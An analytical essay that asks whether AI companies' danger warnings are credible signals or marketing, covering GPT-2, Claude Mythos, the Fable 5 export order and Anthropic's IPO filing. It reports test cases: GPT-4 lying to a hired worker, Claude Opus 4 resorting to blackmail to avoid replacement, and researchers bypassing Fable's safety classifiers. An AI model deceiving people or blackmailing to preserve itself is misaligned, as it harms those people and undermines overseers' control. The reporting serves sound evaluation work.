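Spence imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, because the more productive find studying easier. Education does not improve anyone's work. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he gets without studying. A more productive worker who studied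 would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

If studying were equally hard for more and less productive workers, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. A *costly signal* therefore has to be an act that would not be worthwhile for someone whose message was false. Spence noted that students need not think of themselves as signalling. Likewise, an AI company may act purely out of conscience and still tell investors something about its model.

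A danger message does roughly the same political damage to a company with a weak model as to one with a strong model, so that damage fails Spence's test. The risk of embarrassment comes closer to passing. A company that warns about a model it will release next month will look foolish if the model is mediocre, while a company that warns about the 2030s runs no such risk for years. Spence wrote about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies release models often, so they have more to lose from a false alarm if people remember it.

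Withholding a model doesn't give companies the costly signal they need, even though they give up sales. It fails Spence's condition even more clearly than the warning does, because the company with the weak model gives up less. Suppose a strong model would earn $1 billion during the months its maker holds it back, and a weak one $50 million. If investors add $300 million to the value of any company that withholds a model as too dangerous, the maker of the weak model gains $250 million by withholding it, and the maker of the strong model loses $700 million. Investors who rewarded withholding for its own sake would therefore mostly reward companies with little to sell.

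A strong company might lose less than this in practice. It could use the model for its own research, save the expensive computing power that customers would have used, or sell access to a few buyers at a high price. Its loss might then be as small as a weak company's, so withholding the model would still not distinguish the two.

Outside testing can restore credibility because a company with a weak model is unlikely to pass. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with "hard" information, where the truth limits what the sender can show. If independent testers pass 90 per cent of breakthrough models and only 5 per cent of others, a pass raises the investor's estimate from the 27 per cent left after imitation to about 87 per cent. That is far higher than the warning could achieve even before anyone imitated it. For this to work, the testers must choose the tests and be free to publish a failure. Restricted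 release can provide a similar check if the chosen users report what they find, as the companies given Claude Mythos were able to do.

Once outsiders have confirmed that a model is strong, they know that a company withholding it is giving up a lot of money, which is evidence that the company believes its warning. An employee who gives up shares to speak provides similar evidence, since most people who did not believe what they were saying would keep the shares.

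### Admitting a weakness

Some critics think warnings work by making a company seem honest. The columnist in *The Straits Times* cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers became more persuasive by acknowledging weaknesses in their case, and suggests that Altman has long known this. In his twenties, he told a *Wall Street Journal* reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product.

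The studies began in the US War Department. *The Communication* (Cohen, 1964) describes an experiment that Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield ran with soldiers in 1945 and published in 1949. One group of 214 soldiers heard a 15-minute talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. Another 214 heard the same talk with four extra minutes on America's advantages and Japan's weaknesses, and 197 heard no talk. Both talks changed many minds, but neither did better overall. The two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had expected a short war and on the better educated, while the one-sided talk worked better on those who already agreed and on the less educated.

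The experiment supports the columnist's statement about educated or sceptical audiences, but it does not show that admitting weaknesses helps in general. A later experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis found a more lasting benefit. People heard a one-sided or a two-sided talk arguing that Russia would not be able to make atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of them heard the opposing case. Among that half, those who had heard the two-sided talk held on to their opinion better. The two-sided talk had no such advantage among the others.

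Researchers pooled experiments of this type in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. On subjects other than advertising, they found that speakers who raised objections and answered them were more credible and more persuasive than speakers who ignored them. Speakers who raised objections without answering them were less persuasive than speakers who ignored them, and no more credible. In advertising, answering the objections made no clear difference, although few studies had tested it. A company that says its product might kill everyone, and admits that it does not know how to prevent this, has raised a serious objection without answering it.

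Cohen reports another experiment that is closer to what the critics describe. Students heard an alarming account of problems with grading and were told that grading "on the curve" would solve them. Their attitudes changed more when they heard the solution after the alarming account than when they heard it before. AI companies now often give a warning and then a remedy. The Straits Times points to a 13-page document in which OpenAI discussed lost jobs and then proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on robots and a four-day week. But the students were judging an idea that cost them nothing, and OpenAI does not sell the wealth fund it proposed.

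Investors and corporate software buyers are mostly educated, often sceptical, and certain to hear the other side from competitors, so two-sided messages should suit them. But their situation differs from that of the soldiers, who had no way to check the talk they heard about Japan and nothing to buy, and whose opinions were what the experimenters measured. A company can try a model on its own work before signing a contract, and an investor can read the accounts. The critics also need to decide whether an audience hears the warning as a confession, which may make the company look honest, or as a boast, which may make the product look powerful but doesn't make the company seem candid.

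### Forbidden and scarce goods

Warnings may also make people want a thing because they resent being told to avoid it. Psychologists call this resentment *reactance* and the resulting attraction the "forbidden fruit" effect. Bushman and Stack (1996) gave 360 American college students descriptions of 12 invented films and found that warning labels made violent films more attractive.

Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that warnings had attracted people in earlier studies because those studies showed a prominent warning and very little else. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the real covers of little-known films and games, with age ratings and warning symbols of normal size. On a ten-point scale, pupils too young for a product according to its age rating gave it 6.01 on average, and those old enough gave it 6.02. Warning symbols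 for violence, sex and bad language slightly lowered the scores, and the drop among 9- to 11-year-olds, from 6.45 to 6.12, was statistically significant. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size earlier studies had found. Gosselt and colleagues also cite a 2003 summary of the earlier research, in which the attraction of forbidden media rose until about the age of 22 and then declined, and few people who buy software for a company are younger than that.

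A warning can change what people do even when it doesn't change how much they want something. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, offered 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. Some saw a warning from the US Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease. They said they wanted the full-fat cheese about as much as students who saw no label, but when they had to pick one to eat, they tended to choose a lower-fat cheese. An experiment that measured only desire would have missed this effect, and critics who infer sales from public fascination with a dangerous AI model could make the same mistake.

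Bushman thought viewers can tell themselves that television violence harms only other people, but can't tell themselves that about fat in their own arteries. A student who refuses the cheese protects her own heart. AI warnings mostly concern harms, such as human extinction, that a company can't noticeably protect itself from by refusing to buy a model. Such warnings give the company little reason not to buy, so the cheese experiment may overstate how much they deter buyers. A warning that the model might leak the company's own files would be closer to the warning about heart disease.

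Scarcity could add to the appeal of a model that few people are allowed to use. *Commodity theory* predicts that people value a thing more when it is unavailable or takes effort to get. Gosselt and colleagues describe an experiment by Simmons (1992) in which 65 college students ranked nine rock albums. Students who read that one album was the only one declared legally obscene in Great Britain ranked it higher than students who did not. This label marked the album as both shocking and officially condemned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarcity from the forbidden-fruit effect. The experiment also didn't test whether students would pay more for the album.

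A business might sensibly want a restricted model without any of this psychology, because it may lose customers to competitors that have access. The effect of scarcity applies less directly to investors, because withholding a model does not make the company's shares scarcer.

Research by Wallach, Tanenbaum and Blair (2026) suggests that discouraging the wrong customers can work better than trying to convince everybody. They give the example of a mattress shop that shows a firmness scale from 1 to 10 and says its mattress is not for people who want either extreme. This tells the remaining customers that the mattress suits them. A warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't tell any customers that the product suits them, because it applies equally to people who buy the product and people who don't.

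## Danger announcements compared with what followed

The most direct test of the accuracy claim is to compare a company's warnings about a model with what the model did once people used it. If a company withholds a model and no harm follows, the warning may have been false, or withholding the model may have prevented the harm. Looking at what happened after the company lifted the restriction, or after someone else published an equally capable model, can help distinguish between these explanations.

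### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text a user typed in. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, but newspapers described GPT-2 as an AI that was too dangerous to release.

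At first outsiders could check very little, because they had only the small version and some samples. The best-known sample was a news story about unicorns that spoke English, which OpenAI disclosed had taken ten tries. The company expected other researchers to be able to reproduce its work, and in August two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so with about $50,000 worth of computing. They put their full-sized copy online for anyone to download.

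OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model in November 2019. It reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In tests by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so the last stage made little difference to credibility. Altman later said the fears about GPT-2 had been misplaced.

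Withholding the model can't explain why so little happened, because anyone could download a close copy from August 2019 and the original from November. GPT-2's text tended to drift off topic after a few paragraphs, so a propagandist would have had to rewrite much of it. OpenAI's 2019 warning was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about what people would try to do with its successors. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. None had attracted much of an audience.

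### Two stories from test reports

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown without help. During the testing, a hired worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it had trouble seeing. OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at all three, but people who retold the story of the worker seldom mentioned that result.

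Readers could not have learned from the card how much help the model had. According to the center's later account, a human tester operated the web browser for the model and suggested the website where it found the worker. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on the day it published the card, but not the early version the center had tested, so outsiders had to rely on the center for these details. The story is decent evidence that a language model will lie to get a task done, but poor evidence that GPT-4 could have run such a scheme alone.

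Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes the model threatening to expose an invented employee's affair. Testers had asked the model to act as an office assistant and given it emails that revealed the affair and the plan to replace the model soon. The model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described a replacement that shared its values.

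In this case, the exaggeration came mostly from the news coverage. Anthropic's card explained that the testers had deliberately left the model almost no options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, but many headlines reported the blackmail without this context. When the model had other options, it preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public on the same day, with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. A month later it published a larger set of experiments on 16 models from several developers, and released the code so that anyone could repeat them. Models from every developer tested sometimes chose blackmail or a similarly harmful action. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

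The lack of real cases does not make the warning false, because it concerned what a model might do when cornered, and few offices had put a model in that position. But the experiments don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work. In the later experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This weakens the suspicion that the model was only playing a part.

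### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was unusually specific. On 7 April 2026, the company reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic warned that if these abilities spread to careless or hostile users, the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

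Much of the argument over Mythos comes from some people talking about finding software flaws and others about exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program's code, and exploiting it means working out how to use that mistake to crash a computer or take it over. An attacker needs to do both, but a defender can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They shared up to $100 million worth of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to everyone, but hoped to release equally capable ones once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses.

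Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, though he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. Anthropic was giving its partners $100 million worth of the product, not charging them that amount. But giving away a costly product for a few months is also a normal way to win customers, and the partners would have to pay to keep using it.

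OpenAI was about to do what Altman, its own chief executive, was criticising Anthropic for. Within days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was preparing an advanced security model that it would also offer only to a limited group, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. OpenAI may have been copying a successful advertisement, or it may have built a similar model and reached the same conclusion about its dangers.

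### The missing error rates

In April outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's claim. In the company's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed and that describing them would help attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, strings of characters computed from documents they were keeping secret. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. Until then, the hash can't show that the document describes a serious flaw.

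The figure of "thousands" was an extrapolation. Anthropic had hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, there would be thousands of severe flaws. That estimate depends on the sample resembling the rest, but the 198 may well have been better than average because Anthropic was sending its contractors the flaws that looked most severe.

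In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin complained that the 244-page system card had no list of flaws and no false-positive rate, meaning the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Tom's Hardware emphasized the 198 reviews, but it wrongly described one of Anthropic's experiments as a test of more than 7,000 pieces of software. Anthropic had tested about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 projects.

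Anthropic published some of the missing rates in May, in its *Project Glasswing* update. By then, reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated as high or critical in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They found that 90.6 per cent of the flaws were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. Mythos had reported 6,202 such flaws in open-source projects, so at that rate nearly 3,900 would deserve the rating. That supports the claim of "thousands", although more than a third of the checked flaws were milder than Mythos had rated them or did not exist.

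Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, rated the flaws lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two severity categories and maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Claude probably overstated the severity, because the independent reviewers had also lowered its ratings, though some maintainers may prefer to think well of their own code.

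Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while only 202 had been fixed, which made him doubt its claim that 91.4 per cent were real. This comparison is a little unfair to the company, because fixing a flaw can take weeks, much longer than withdrawing a report. The withdrawn findings were about 9 per cent of the 2,736 in Anthropic's ledger, close to the error rate the company had stated, though most of the others still awaited a verdict. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had a stronger complaint that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws while the ledger showed 202.

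### What independent testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a task of 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

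Those results support Anthropic's claim, but the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos also failed the institute's second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

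An American government test also put Mythos ahead. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic then sold to the public. Governments had access that most researchers lacked, so outside researchers who wanted to examine the claim had to test whether public models could do the same things.

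AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, gave other models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its showcase flaws. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Sceptics cited this result widely, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that AISLE had told the models which code to look at and given them hints about what to look for. Finding a flaw with that help is much easier than finding it in an entire codebase.

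*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a harder version of the test. The models had to find six flaws linked to Mythos, and received the right file but no description of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 found one of them, and only once. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, produced many candidates but found none. This suggests Mythos had a real advantage, but Anthropic also ran its system on OpenBSD a thousand times, for just under $20,000, to find the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. Another model might have found more with the same number of attempts.

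The sceptics' strongest example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a low-severity security flaw. Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". But curl's developers had already searched the code with several other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. At Mozilla, testers using Mythos found 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as they had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

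The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) went further than Stenberg in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and flatly denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that Anthropic refused to release the details and expected people to trust it. He was right that the public could not check the data, but that is a reason to doubt the claim of superiority and does not show that it is false.

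### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into an index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Anthropic's own results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

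Epoch AI also explained why sensible people had disagreed. Some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Other tests had become so easy for the best models that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 per cent more severe flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. A much better tool may explain the increase, but so may the amount of searching, since Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million worth of it for free. If 50 organisations had each suddenly spent $2 million on searching with an older model, they would also have found many flaws. Nobody has published a comparison of the new and older models on the same code with the same budget, which would settle the question.

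Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main advantages of Mythos were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. The later ledger figures cast some doubt on how good that judgement was in absolute terms, but Mythos could overrate half its findings and still judge better than older models. The review confirmed Anthropic's claims about exploiting flaws, which is more dangerous than finding them. A company that only wanted attention would have been less likely to get this right.

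### The release of Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released one to the public, Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 uses the same underlying system as a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, but adds classifiers, smaller AI programs that block suspicious requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

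Critics could reasonably find the timing awkward. The May statement may still have been true when Anthropic wrote it, because the company says it doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. It had also told readers to expect a general release "in the near future". But people who took the April and May announcements to mean that such a release was far off had some reason to feel misled.

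On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both new models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the order but said it would obey (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). It could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut out everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose computer was sending Fable a greeting every minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 that evening, New York time, less than five hours after the order arrived. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

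Researchers at Amazon had prompted the dispute by getting past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them wrote an equivalent demonstration. If that is right, the bypass did not give anyone a dangerous new ability. But the government had not published its order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so outsiders had only one side's account of the evidence.

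The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

Although governments do not usually help companies advertise, the order does not prove that the danger was real. Anthropic had been discussing the dangers of Mythos with US officials since at least April, so their alarm was not independent of the company's. The episode is better evidence that warnings can hurt the company that issues them. In April it suited Anthropic to stress how exceptional its model was, but in June the company was trying to persuade officials that what Fable had done was routine. These positions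 are consistent, because Fable had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. Still, the earlier warnings can't have made it easier to persuade officials in June, and Anthropic lost the use of its best product for 18 days.

OpenAI met the same difficulty later in June, when the administration asked it to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Axios also reported that other security tools already rivalled both companies' models at finding and exploiting serious flaws. One of these tools, AISLE, had found six of the 18 flaws recently disclosed in curl.

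### Did the attacks come?

No wave of AI-driven break-ins is visible in the figures for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have used, or 1.4 per cent of all flaws published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that this is about the same rate as for other flaws.

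The percentage can fall even if attackers are just as busy, because AI helped people publish more flaws. ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future counted 215 actively exploited flaws, 34 per cent more than a year before. But Recorded Future (2026) judged that most attackers who used AI were adding it to their existing methods. Neither company's figures can show how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves.

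These figures are also a poor test of Anthropic's warning because it concerned what would happen if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, which they did not in the first half of 2026. Mythos Preview was limited to selected users, and Fable 5 was open to the public for about three days in June, with its safeguards on. GPT-5.5 was publicly available and caused no catastrophe, as sceptics remarked, but by Epoch AI's measure it was much weaker than Mythos at exploiting flaws. The precautions may have prevented harm, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared.

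OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 eventually got a clean test because the company published the whole model without safeguards. Anthropic has not done that with any version of Mythos. In October 2026 it created three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. Defenders keep fixing flaws, so an attacker who gets a model as capable as Mythos in 2027 will face somewhat more secure software than Anthropic was worried about in April 2026. If little harm follows, Project Glasswing may deserve some of the credit, but it will be hard to say how much.

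### Admitting to an incident

Companies also issue danger messages about harm their systems have already helped cause. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few attacks had succeeded. Tom's Hardware includes this report among the alarming publications that Anthropic uses to its advantage. That criticism has some merit, because the report makes Claude look good enough for spies to use and Anthropic look alert enough to catch them. By publishing it, Anthropic also told the victims that the attackers had used its product.

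The incidents of 2026 were less flattering. When Anthropic described the Amazon bypass in June, it admitted a weakness in safeguards it had advertised as its strongest ever, although it had to give customers some explanation for Fable's disappearance. In July, Willison published an article about what its title called "OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models. Such an accident may make an AI system look powerful, but admitting to it risks a lawsuit from the injured company, and a sales department would have much safer ways to make the same impression.

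| Case | Warning | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People would mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | Little known misuse, even after anyone could download the full model | Overstated for this model |
| GPT-4 and the hired worker, 2023 | The model deceived a person to get past a puzzle | A tester had helped, and the model did badly at acting alone | True about the lie, misleading about independence |
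| Claude Opus 4 and blackmail, 2025 | A cornered model may resort to blackmail | Other developers' models sometimes did the same in similar experiments | Accurate about the experiment; frequency in real use unknown |
| Mythos, exploiting flaws, 2026 | A leap beyond earlier models | British and American government tests; about seven months ahead of trend | Accurate |
| Mythos, finding flaws, 2026 | Thousands of severe flaws | About 90 per cent of checked flaws were real, but many were less severe than Claude thought | Number plausible, severity overstated, gain over older models unclear |
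| Mythos, wider consequences, 2026 | Severe damage if such abilities spread | No clear wave of attacks while access was restricted | Undecided |

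## What warnings do to investment

The price of a company's shares depends on what investors expect it to earn, so a danger message can move the price by changing their expectations. When the possible profits are enormous, even a small change counts for a lot. Suppose an investor thinks an AI company will be worth $500 billion if AI remains ordinary software, and $10 trillion if it takes over much of the world's office work. (These figures are invented.) If she gives the second outcome a 5 per cent chance, she values the company at

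0.95 × $0.5 trillion + 0.05 × $10 trillion = $0.975 trillion

If a warning about mass unemployment leads her to put that chance at 10 per cent, her estimate rises to $1.45 trillion, because she treats the wages workers might lose as the size of the market.

Fear of missing out can then bring in investors who don't find the warning convincing. A fund manager may lose clients if she stays out while her competitors grow rich, but she will probably keep her job if she invests and everyone loses money together. To attract this money, the company giving the warning must also seem to be ahead of its competitors or the safest owner of a dangerous technology. Anthropic tells investors that only AI can confront the threats AI poses, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times. By that argument, the danger also creates a market for protection.

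The same warning can also lower the investor's estimate, because lawmakers hear it too. Suppose they delay the most powerful models by three years. If she discounts future money by 15 per cent a year, the $10 trillion is worth about $6.6 trillion to her today, and her estimate falls from $1.45 trillion to about $1.11 trillion. The delay removes nearly three-quarters of what the warning added. A five-year delay would leave her estimate lower than it was before she heard the warning.

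In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes mentions other ways badly behaved AI could cost investors money: lawsuits, higher security spending, slower deployment and a loss of trust among business customers. Rolfes sees this more as an operational risk than as science fiction, and says the risk grows as companies let AI systems act on their own.

A warning about jobs and a warning about extinction may push AI share prices in opposite directions. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI might suddenly take most people's wages and enrich the owners of AI companies. People who fear this have a reason to buy AI shares as insurance, even at a high price, because the shares would pay out just when their wages disappeared. The risk of extinction reduces what they will pay, because AI is most likely to kill everyone in the same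 futures in which it produces enormous growth, so they may not survive to collect the insurance. The model does not measure what real investors believe.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Risk factors, the things that could cost investors money, filled 93 of the 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business and held its IPO in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for them, the Associated Press reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News. That is about 28 per cent of Anthropic's document and 15 per cent of SpaceX's.

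The page count overstates how much Anthropic wrote about dangerous AI, because the 93 pages include ordinary business problems, such as a shortage of computing power, dependence on a few large customers and local opposition to data centres. Anthropic also warned that climate change could raise the cost of cooling its equipment.

In the most quoted sentence, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with suitable safeguards, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. It attributed the concern to policymakers, regulators and researchers as well as its own people. Elsewhere it warned that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance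 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Newspapers generally found the filing alarming, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it played down the danger a good deal. He said Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the difficulty of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. In September, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If Anthropic thought such warnings raised its share price, it was strange to tone them down in a document for investors. But the calmer tone may have come from its lawyers, who presumably had more control over the S-1 than over Amodei's essays.

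The founders' letter to future shareholders comes closer to what the critics describe. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which makes the danger a consequence of the power they are selling. They also said they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. The Associated Press concluded that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

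### Why companies write such pages

US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a company selling shares to discuss what makes the investment risky, and to add a summary if the discussion runs past 15 pages. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important false statement or omission in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk they can think of.

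Companies need particular protection for their forecasts, which often turn out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forecasts from lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings. But Congress excluded forecasts made in connection with an IPO, so Anthropic could not rely on that law for its S-1. It had to rely instead on "bespeaks caution", a doctrine developed by judges, under which a court may dismiss a lawsuit if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. Vague warnings do not help much, which is a reason to write about blackmail and resistance to shutdown instead of "technical difficulties".

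A company can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a lawsuit against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that some had. Anthropic had published its blackmail experiments in 2025, so its lawyers would have found it hard to leave the subject out.

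This law protects investors' money, and companies disclose harm to other people mainly when it may also hurt the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered two-thirds of the incidents in which an AI system failed, but only 2 per cent of those that harmed wider social systems. Of the 383 disclosed incidents in the category that includes system failures and safety problems, 245 appeared in passages that named only the company as the one harmed.

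The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the end of the world in terms of regulation, lost reputation and liability, and they mostly did. For example, Anthropic warned that a serious accident with another company's AI could lead to a public backlash and new rules that would "adversely affect our business". But the lawyers also kept the phrase about existential risks to humanity, though they could have discussed only the financial consequences.

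### What a company may say before it lists

US law also restricts what a company can say outside the filing. A company may not offer shares to the public before it files its S-1, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, it gave no price or number of shares and stated that the announcement was not an offer. It cited Rule 135, which permits a limited notice of this kind. Other rules let a company keep giving customers its usual factual information, but they do not cover forecasts.

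Once the S-1 is public, a company may pitch the shares in meetings, but the rules still limit what it puts in writing. Anthropic cited these rules when it declined to answer columnist Michael Hiltzik's questions for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (L.A. Times, 2026). Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google had to add the text of the interview to its filing.

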